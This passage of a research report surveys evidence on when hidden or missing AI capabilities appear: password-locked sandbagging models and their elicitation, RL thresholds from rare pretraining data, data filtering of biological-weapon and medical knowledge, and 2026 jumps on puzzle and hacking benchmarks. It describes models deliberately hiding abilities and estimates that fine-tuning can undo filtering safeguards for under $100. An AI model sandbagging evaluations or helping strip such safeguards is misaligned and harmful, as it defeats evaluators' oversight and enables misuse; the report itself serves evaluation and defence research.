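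A fair objection is that fine-tuning hid these abilities, so it is not surprising that fine-tuning could bring them back. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training small models, with 18 million parameters, to hide an ability from the start. Unlocking it took two to four times as much data, which is still not much. An objection that is harder to answer is that the researchers had specifically trained their larger models to be good at the hidden task. An ability that a model picked up incidentally during pretraining may be more difficult to bring out.

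Later work has mostly confirmed the main result. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested models built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama and found that one correct demonstration of a task restored all the ability they were hiding on it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found that reference-grafting recovered hidden abilities about as well as fine-tuning in eleven locked models.

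Gains in the same experiments are hard to interpret. Some ordinary models, which were hiding nothing, also gained 10 points from a single demonstration. One model improved by about 35 points on a test where the password added only 13, so even the password had not brought out its best performance. Transfer between tasks was also unreliable. Taylor and colleagues saw strong transfer in a model that underperformed on many tasks and almost none in a model that underperformed on just one. An evaluator therefore can't safely assume that training on a harmless task will reveal a hidden dangerous ability.

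### A context that was rare in pretraining

Password-locked models show what happens when an ability is certainly present, but studying one that is barely present requires controlling the pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems.

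Each problem had a chain of 2 to 20 arithmetic operations and a context that supplied the wording. The common context was animals in a zoo and the rare one was teachers and schools, but the arithmetic was the same in both. In pretraining, the models trained on zoo problems of every length but only on school problems with two operations, the shortest kind. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of each model's pretraining data. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems of all lengths, half of them about schools.

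They scored the models by pass@128, which gives a model 128 attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. An attempt had to get every step right as well as the final number, so lucky guesses did not count. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, then pass@128 = 1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | pass@128 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.3% |
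| 0.1% | 12% |
| 1% | 72% |
| 5% | 99.9% |

A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries on each problem scores about 1% on an ordinary test, but about 72% on pass@128, which counts a problem as solved if any of 128 independent attempts succeeds. If reinforcement learning raises the ordinary score but not pass@128, it has made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. A rise in pass@128 means the model now solves problems it almost never solved before.

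When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to teach models to apply longer chains of arithmetic to those problems. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 60 points in pass@128. The models that failed had trained on about 100,000 school problems during reinforcement learning, but their rewards did not improve.

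The 1% result does not establish a general threshold, because the researchers tested nothing between 0.1% and 1% and used a single model size. If the critical frequency falls as models grow, as it did in the biography experiments, a larger model might need a much smaller share. The content of the rare examples also mattered, as well as their number. In another experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of pretraining but came in every length from 2 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning still improved results on school problems substantially, even when it used only zoo problems.

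Reinforcement learning also needed enough school problems in its data. When short school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning achieved very little with no school problems or with 1% (about 2,000 problems). With 10%, or about 20,000 problems, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points, and larger shares added little more. That is a modest dataset, and the problems need only checkable answers, not worked solutions.

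### What reinforcement learning has to work with

These thresholds make sense given how reinforcement learning works. Zhang and colleagues had their models make six attempts at each problem, and if all six fail, there is no success to reinforce. With six attempts at each of 100,000 problems, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will solve about 60 problems, while one that succeeds once in 10 million will most likely solve none, even though both would score zero on almost any ordinary test.

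*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that this expected number of successful groups determined the outcome in small artificial models. Below a threshold, reinforcement learning strengthened what the model already tended to do, while above it the model discovered the new behaviour and applied it widely. Near the threshold the result depended on chance, so a single run could mislead in either direction, as in the seed experiments by Zhao and colleagues. But the researchers' formula did not work for new model sizes, so it can't yet forecast anything about a large model.

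*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a model saved during pretraining. Copies that had a higher pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) before this training generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. A forecaster can therefore learn more about what a weak model could soon do by giving it many attempts at each problem instead of one.

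Zhang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do if the training problems are slightly harder than those in pretraining. Some researchers have concluded that it only sharpens existing abilities. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then applied reinforcement learning. It never raised pass@128 on problems within that range. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points on harder problems. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations achieved little, presumably because the models solved them too rarely.

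A model can gain an ability it did not have, provided it already has the parts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes how Yuan and colleagues trained models on individual functions, such as f and g, but never on applying one to the result of the other. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them. This case is hard to classify as either elicitation or teaching, because the models already had each function but not the combination.

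How often the component steps of an ability occur in pretraining may not be enough to predict whether a little further training will bring it out. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) studied a task that models solve through a series of simplifying steps. Reinforcement learning could compress several steps into one, but only after pretraining that had favoured those steps locally. A control model pretrained on a similar overall share of the same steps did not show the same improvement from reinforcement learning.

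### Where exposure was close to nothing

One good demonstration restored a hidden coding ability in the password-locked models, whereas 100,000 rewarded problems in Zhang and colleagues' experiments did not improve performance in a context that pretraining had barely covered. The comparison is not quite fair, because a demonstration gives the model a correct solution and a reward only scores the model's own attempts. Zhang and colleagues did not try demonstrations on the models with 0% or 0.1% exposure, and demonstrations might well have worked there. In their experiments with longer problems, using part of the compute to train on worked solutions before reinforcement learning gave scores 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

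Worked examples can teach an absent ability, but the number required depends on how many separate things are missing. Donoway and colleagues use a simple model in which each example covers one of n concepts at random and the learner must meet all of them. The expected number of examples is

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

which is about 520 for 100 concepts and 7,500 for 1,000. A test format counts as one concept, or a few, whereas a subject such as virology involves thousands. A small dataset is thus a serious threat when the model has the knowledge but has not practised using it, and much less of one when pretraining left the knowledge out.

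## What it costs to restore knowledge that was kept out of the training data

Data filtering removes text on a chosen subject before pretraining so that the model does not learn that subject. Developers use it as a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. It is also the most direct causal test of the scarce-data view, because it creates the scarcity on purpose. Researchers can train a filtered and an unfiltered model with the same number of parameters and amount of compute. If only the unfiltered model gains an ability, scale cannot explain the difference. The amount of data and compute needed to bring the filtered model up to the unfiltered model's level then gives a rough measure of how much was missing.

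Kandpal and colleagues ran a version of this test by deleting documents that contained the answers to trivia questions, but the model they trained without those documents also trained for fewer steps. In newer experiments, researchers remove a whole subject from the training data, keep the length of training the same, and then try to teach the model that subject.

### Removing a subject from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

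O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, filtering the data for some of them to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. They tested for this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of four-option questions that experts wrote to be harmless in themselves but to indicate such knowledge. The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in a final stage with more scientific text. In a gentler version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only 5% of that stage's documents. The filtered models were trained twice on a little of the remaining text, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

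| Model | WMDP-Bio, lettered options | WMDP-Bio, cloze scoring | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Gentler filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing scores 25% on all three tests. With cloze scoring, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, while their general knowledge hardly declined. With lettered options, they still did somewhat better than guessing, possibly because they could spot clues in the wording. On the full benchmark, always picking the longest option scores 46%. The researchers had already dropped questions that three larger models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

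Lack of practice with the test format does not explain the gap. The researchers trained the unfiltered model and the gently filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU's training set. Each gained about 2 points, and the gap stayed at nearly 10. Chance is an unlikely cause too, since two more filtered models, with other combinations of the filters, scored within a few points of the first two. (There was only one unfiltered model to compare them with.)

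The filtered models did not seem to contain the knowledge in a suppressed form either. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a subject. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores, as one would expect if they had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

With the help of another AI model, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, so they evidently could handle the question format and understand the text, but lacked the facts.

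Filtering works less well on behaviour that requires no precise knowledge. The same researchers tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another group had pretrained without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than an unfiltered model, and a few examples in the prompt worked on it even better. They suggest that filtering can keep out facts that appear in only a small part of the data, but not general tendencies. If so, scarce data better explains why a model lacks some knowledge than why it lacks a tendency.

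The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens to try to restore the knowledge, going twice through 24,453 papers on the filtered subject. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers describe the filtered models as resistant up to the end of this attack, the longest they tried.

### Medical text and the 7,000-fold slowdown

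O'Brien's team filtered at only one model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) examined how the effect of filtering changes as models grow. They used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text.

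They compared two ways of filtering. Document filtering drops a whole page if a classifier judges it to be medical. Token filtering removes only the medical words and passages, and its most effective version replaces them with a blank marker. The difference matters because medical content is scattered across the web. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, and about half the tokens in the documents labelled medical were about something else.

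To measure the effect, they asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

slowdown = compute of the filtered model / compute of an unfiltered model with the same medical loss

For the largest model, token filtering caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, and document filtering caused one of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The larger figure, 7,000, compares pretraining runs, so it doesn't measure how much compute it would take to restore medical knowledge by fine-tuning. It can be converted to a difference in model size, because compute grows with the square of model size when training text grows in proportion to parameters. By that conversion, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the one with document filtering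 about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the curve for unfiltered models below the range that Rathi and Radford tested. It is safer to treat it as a sign that the difference is very large than as a precise measurement.

The largest filtered models also scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on subjects further from medicine. Small labelling errors made filtering much less effective, and so did starting it late. When filtering began only after 40% of training, the slowdown was about ten times smaller. This does not fit easily with the account by Huang and colleagues, in which later text overwrites rare material, because the models apparently kept much of what they had learned early on. But medicine is not rare in ordinary web text, so the two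 results may both be right.

When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers, undoing token filtering took about nine times as much data as undoing document filtering. As models grew, the compute needed to recover the filtered knowledge fell as a share of pretraining compute.

### Viral proteins and a gap that grows with size

Protein language models show the effect of model size more clearly. They train on protein sequences instead of sentences and learn to predict hidden amino acids from the surrounding ones. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins, each on about 315 billion tokens. The filter removed just 0.9% of the sequences, or 4.8% when it also removed close relatives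 of the viral proteins.

Removing the viral proteins raised the loss on new viral proteins by 0.006 nats in the smallest model and 0.173 nats in the largest. Loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 nats. The effect on viral proteins grew with each step up in size because the unfiltered models improved faster than the filtered ones, although both improved. It also grew throughout training at the two largest sizes, so longer runs would probably have shown a bigger effect.

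Narrower filters, which removed only some families of viruses, give good evidence that the missing data caused the drop in performance. A 650-million-parameter model got worse by much more on the families missing from its data than on the others. A general loss of quality from having less data would not produce that pattern.

However, the results varied widely around the average, and a single family of viruses accounted for about three-quarters of the added loss in the largest model. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

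Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all the lost performance. In the most expensive case, a 3-billion-parameter model, this took between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Maiwald and colleagues estimated the cost at $47 to $79, assuming $4 per hour for a high-end GPU.

### Whether larger models are harder to restore

The two studies of model size seem to contradict each other. Rathi and Radford found that the share of the pretraining budget needed to recover the withheld knowledge falls as models grow, while Maiwald and colleagues, who note the conflict, found that it rises.

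Much of the difference arises because each team divided the number of fine-tuning tokens by the amount of training data. The protein models all trained on the same amount of data, so this share could rise only if the number of fine-tuning tokens rose. In the medical experiments, a model ten times larger trained on ten times as much text, so the share would fall by a factor of ten even if recovery always took the same number of tokens.

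Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment in *DETER* and published the token counts needed to check this. The table compares their figures with those for the protein models with the broadest filter. The shares and the medical compute figures are calculated from their token counts, using about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter and the six-times rule. Each protein model recovered between two fine-tuning steps, and its token counts are calculated from those steps.

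| Filtered material | Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens to recover | Share of pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical documents | 113 million | 130,000 | 0.006% | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Medical documents | 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 0.0005% | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Medical tokens | 113 million | 160,000 | 0.007% | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Medical tokens | 1.03 billion | 230,000 | 0.001% | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
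| Viral proteins | 150 million | 260–390 million | 0.08–0.12% | 2.9–4.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Viral proteins | 650 million | 0.9–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% | 4.1–4.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Viral proteins | 3 billion | 0.8–1.3 billion | 0.25–0.42% | 1.4–2.4 × 10¹⁹ |

As models grew, the number of tokens fell slightly with document filtering, while the share fell twelvefold. With token filtering, the number of tokens rose by almost half, but the share still fell. The largest token-filtered model also had a somewhat stricter filter, which may account for part of the rise. Total compute increased in every case because each token takes more compute to process in a larger model.

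Protein models with 650 million parameters still needed at least twice as many tokens as those with 150 million, while nothing comparable happened with medical documents. Maiwald and colleagues explain their result by two opposing effects. Larger models learn more from each fine-tuning step, but they also have a bigger gap to close, and in their experiments the bigger gap had the stronger effect. The evidence is weaker for the largest model, which the researchers tested at only four points during fine-tuning. The token ranges for 650 million and 3 billion parameters overlap, so the number of tokens needed may have stopped rising.

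The medical token counts are low, and they depend on a lenient test. A hundred thousand tokens is about 80,000 words, the length of a novel, which is too little text to restore a model's knowledge of medicine. In these experiments, a filtered model had recovered once its loss on medical papers matched the unfiltered model's. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so a filtered model could probably close part of the gap by learning how medical papers are written. A test of thousands of separate facts, such as WMDP-Bio, is much harder to pass, which may be one reason 305 million tokens had so little effect in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues.

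### How a tamper-resistant model can cost under $100 to undo

| Study | Model size | Data for restoring the knowledge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens, the longest attack tried | About $50 to $170 of computing |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | About nine times as much after token filtering as after document filtering, at 1.8 billion | A falling share of pretraining compute as models grow |
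| Glarou and Jaggi | 113 million to 1.03 billion | 100,000 tokens (document filtering) or 230,000 (token filtering), at 1.03 billion | Less than one cent of computing |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens, at 3 billion | $47 to $79 of computing |

The prices in the first row need some explanation. O'Brien and colleagues report that their fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Maiwald and colleagues take this to cover all four of the fine-tuning runs and price a single run at about $50. If each run took 17 hours, the same hourly rate would give $170. They also treat the 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost performance, whereas the original paper presents it as an amount that the models withstood. The price is therefore that of a serious attempt, which may or may not have been enough. (The entry of less than one cent applies the protein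 study's prices to the medical experiment.)

"Tamper-resistant" here means more resistant than other safeguards, most of which fail after a few dozen or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Surviving thousands of steps is a great improvement, but even 10,000 steps is little work in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens involved are about 1/1,800 of the model's original training data. One pretraining run took around 15,600 GPU-hours, which would cost more than $60,000 at $4 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand more.

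O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data would be harder to get than computing power. WMDP reports a cost of more than $200,000 for its datasets and questions, which cover more than biology. O'Brien and colleagues think a suitable fine-tuning dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert effort. That would be hundreds of times the price of the computing, though nobody has measured how much less effective an attack would be with cheaper data.

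In all these experiments, the attacker got the data for free. In the biology experiment, the fine-tuning data included papers that had been used to write the benchmark's questions. A real attacker would probably have less relevant data. The filtered models' resistance is more impressive given these advantages, but the prices in the table leave out the cost of obtaining the data, which might be the largest expense.

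Restoring the knowledge can be cheap. Protein sequences are mostly public, so Maiwald and colleagues think it reasonable to ignore the cost of finding them. When a subject's data is public and already well organised, filtering alone offers little protection against a determined person with $80 to spend. The researchers suggest controlling access to certain data as well as to models.

An attacker who has the right documents may not need to fine-tune, since filtered models can use information supplied in the prompt. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking made this harder, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with documents in the prompt. Supplying documents in the prompt is limited by the same shortage, because someone has to find them first. A person who already has them may also gain less from the model.

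Developers can make the missing knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi interrupted pretraining every 50 steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to recover the knowledge, about 20 times as many as after document filtering alone. That is still a small dataset. By the end of a longer attack, the model had no advantage over a token-filtered one on medical questions.

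Model size raises the cost too. If a trillion-parameter model needed as many fine-tuning tokens as the 3-billion-parameter protein model, the computing would cost roughly $16,000 to $26,000. This estimate is only a rough one because it extrapolates to a model more than 300 times larger. At that price, the attack would be too expensive for some people, but not for a company or a well-funded group.

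### Why the gap widens with scale

In both filtering studies that varied model size, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. This is evidence against the view that size alone produces abilities. Maiwald and colleagues cite the same trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

The smallest protein model, with 8 million parameters, predicted the effects of changes to viral proteins about equally well whether or not it was trained on viral data. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 for models trained with viral data and by 0.071 for models trained without it. So about a third of the improvement came from size alone, and the rest required both viral data and a model large enough to learn from it. This would be expected if data and scale work together, as in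 the biography experiments by Gu and colleagues.

The filtered models' improvement also shows that removing data does not always remove the whole ability, because the models could apply some of what they had learned from other proteins. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral proteins. Skills that draw on related material are therefore harder to filter out than isolated facts.

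None of these experiments showed a capability jump. Losses changed gradually with model size, and the only experiment that tested dangerous knowledge on a benchmark used a single model size. The experiments show that missing data can cause missing knowledge in large models, which is a premise of the scarce-data explanation. They don't show whether scarce data also causes that knowledge to appear suddenly.

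The widening gap may also reverse in much larger models, because filters let some material through and the critical frequency falls as models grow. In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list used by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98.2% of the relevant ones, so about one in 56 escaped. Suppose that a 6.9-billion-parameter model was only just large enough to learn a certain fact from the unfiltered data. With the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured, a model about 33 times larger, with some 230 billion parameters, could learn it from what escaped. With an exponent of two-thirds, the lowest of the earlier estimates, the factor would be about 400. Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that sufficiently capable models might learn from the few examples a filter misses.

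A stricter filter would let less through, but it would also remove more harmless text. In the same test, more than half of the documents the keyword list flagged were harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that steers knowledge of a subject into designated parameters during training, so that developers can remove those parameters afterwards. Mislabelled documents do less damage this way, because some of what the model learns from them ends up in the same parameters.

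## What recent jumps in frontier models mean for forecasting dangerous capabilities

Filtering experiments can show the effect of missing data because the researchers choose what the model trains on. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can do this for the strongest models, and developers publish little about those models' training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, but doesn't give amounts. Outsiders trying to explain two sharp jumps in 2026, one in puzzle games and one in hacking, therefore have to rely on scores, test conditions and the developers' statements.

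### Puzzle games: from under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 simple games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. When the benchmark came out in March, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), members of the public had solved every game, while the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. Scores then rose quickly:

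| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Part of the difference came from how the test was run. OpenAI explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning. When it kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model.

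OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, saw the same effect in GPT-6 Astra. In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's score in the standard setup rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. In the adapted setup, it scored above 98% at all of those effort levels. The standard setup had hidden much of what the model could do, as lettered answer options did with early models on MMLU.

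The scoring rule also makes progress look abrupt. A model's score on each level is

(human actions / model's actions)²

and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Suppose that a model completes only the first level of every game and takes three times as many actions as the human baseline. It scores 1/15 × 1/9, or 0.7%. A model that completes four levels with 1.5 times the human number of actions scores about 30%, and one that completes all five at the human rate scores 100%. So a score below 1% is compatible with some ability.

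Even in March, models sometimes failed only because they lacked a strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one public game, but 97.1% when researchers ran it inside software they had built after studying a few of the other games. On another game, the same software made no difference.

None of this explains why GPT-6 Astra did so much better in September than GPT-5.6 Sol had done in July on the same standard setup. The scoring rule could only magnify a real improvement. ARC Prize calls the improvement "a noticeable step-function change". OpenAI has not published the size of either model or the data used to train it.

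Size alone looks like a poor explanation for the recent jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses interactive games. In ARC Prize's list of results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% in late September, two months after Opus 5, from Anthropic's more powerful product line, scored 30.2%. On the older puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, Opus 5 scored higher than Sonnet, 90.4% to 83.9%. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, nearly matched Sonnet on ARC-AGI-2 with 81.7% but scored only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Something specific to interactive games must separate these models. It could be training data or the test setup, since the list does not label which setup each score used.

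Developers had a reason to train for such games once the benchmark was public. Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's gain when it appeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles, where its gain over its predecessor was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It handled a puzzle with common mechanics very well but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that genre of game. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. Both interpretations are reasonable because so few games were tested.

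Memorising the public games should not help much, because the foundation deliberately made the private ones different. But a developer can generate huge numbers of similar tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 correctly used those benchmarks' colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

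If GPT-6 Astra's developers made training games like those in ARC-AGI-3, the model's jump on that benchmark would fit the scarce-data view well. Games with hidden rules are presumably rare in web text, and making them would have removed the shortage. Confirming this would require counting such games in the model's training data and, ideally, training a copy of the model without them.

### A network that one model never beat and the next always did

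Hacking ability rose even more abruptly. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute built as its hardest test of this kind. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run. The institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

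The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. That result would still be fairly likely if its true success rate were somewhat below 100%, but a rate under about 78% would produce it less than one time in twenty.

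Only a complete break-in counts as success, so the effect Schaeffer and colleagues described for all-or-nothing scoring applies here. In a 20-step attack with one try at each step, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 99% would raise the chance of a break-in from about 1% to 82%. In real attacks, a model can retry failed steps, which improves its chances, but a single step it can never complete would still give it a score of zero.

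Tests by the security company Irregular suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol already had many of the component skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
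| Short tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

These gains are large, but few of them look like jumps from complete failure to complete success. They favour the metric view of the Zero Energy result. Scoring parts of the task separately could have shown evaluators that the older model was closer to success than its failures suggested.

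Results on the institute's earlier networks also improved gradually. One version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Performance was still rising at the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so some attempts may have failed only because they reached that limit.

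Other results may reflect uneven training data. Scores for avoiding detection hardly improved while scores on the other short tasks reached 100%, which is odd if a single general skill produced all the gains. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the programmer Simon Willison. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, it scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. People have had time to publish explanations of the older flaws, and a model could train on them. But OpenAI adopted the new version because the old one no longer separated strong models, so the recent flaws may be harder to exploit.

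### What developers say about the origin of these skills

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's gains to years of research across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is too general to rule out any explanation. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but complained that outsiders know little about how it works.

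Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and thinks the model's hacking skills probably come from general improvement. Opus 5 beats its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Anthropic's cyber tests. If Anthropic's description is accurate, a developer can make a model more dangerous without intending to.

But the same document also contains evidence that general ability doesn't fully determine cyber ability. Opus 5 is comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on many general tests and ahead on some, yet it is far worse at exploiting the flaws it finds. The next version, Mythos 5.1, also did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests that Anthropic reported. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, attributes the lag partly to Anthropic's avoiding relevant training and suggests that Mythos also has the advantages of a bigger model.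 Nobody outside Anthropic can separate these two causes without knowing the models' sizes and training data.

Anthropic's "not specifically trained" statement counts against deliberate training as the cause, but it is compatible with the scarce-data view because the relevant material could still have been in the training data. Ordinary web text includes descriptions of software flaws, and practice in programming overlaps with practice in breaking programs. If the critical frequency falls as models grow, a large enough model could learn from such incidental text.

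Developers can also be wrong about their own data. Anthropic first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the ARC series. It later corrected this in the model's *System Card* (2025), stating that it had used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. The reported scores came from a separate set of tasks. OpenAI's o3 also trained on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks before it scored 75.7% on that test in 2024. The best GPT models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Since o3 was also a new kind of reasoning model, it is unclear how much training on those tasks contributed to its score.

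### How a steady average can hide jumps

While these scores jumped, a widely used measure of AI progress followed a steady trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

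Sudden jumps can add up to a steady trend, as Michaud and colleagues argued for pretraining loss. Suppose that a test has 120 tasks, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 6 minutes to 100 hours, and that models always fail a task until their time horizon passes its length, then always succeed. At METR's rate, the horizon grows tenfold in about 12 months, so models pass 40 more tasks each year, or three or four more each month. The total rises in a nearly straight line even though success on each task jumps. Knowing the trend would be enough to predict how many more tasks models would pass next month.

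Predicting which tasks models will be able to do is harder, because they don't master tasks strictly in order of length. Suppose a shortage of training data makes one task as hard for models as an ordinary task four times as long. Models will then be able to do it two doublings late, or about seven months behind the trend. If a developer adds the missing data, the delay could disappear with the next model. This would hardly affect the average, because only one task out of 120 would change.

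METR's trend is therefore not evidence for any one explanation of jumps over the others. It helps predict roughly how capable models will be in general, but forecasting a particular dangerous ability also requires knowing how far models are ahead of or behind the trend on that ability, and why.

### Testing for what fine-tuning could unlock

One way developers allow for hidden ability is to treat an ambiguous test result as positive. OpenAI sets its risk levels in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. Under this policy, a model is at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. After preliminary tests of Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. SecurityWeek reported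 that OpenAI later classified the model as Critical, which meant adding safeguards before release.

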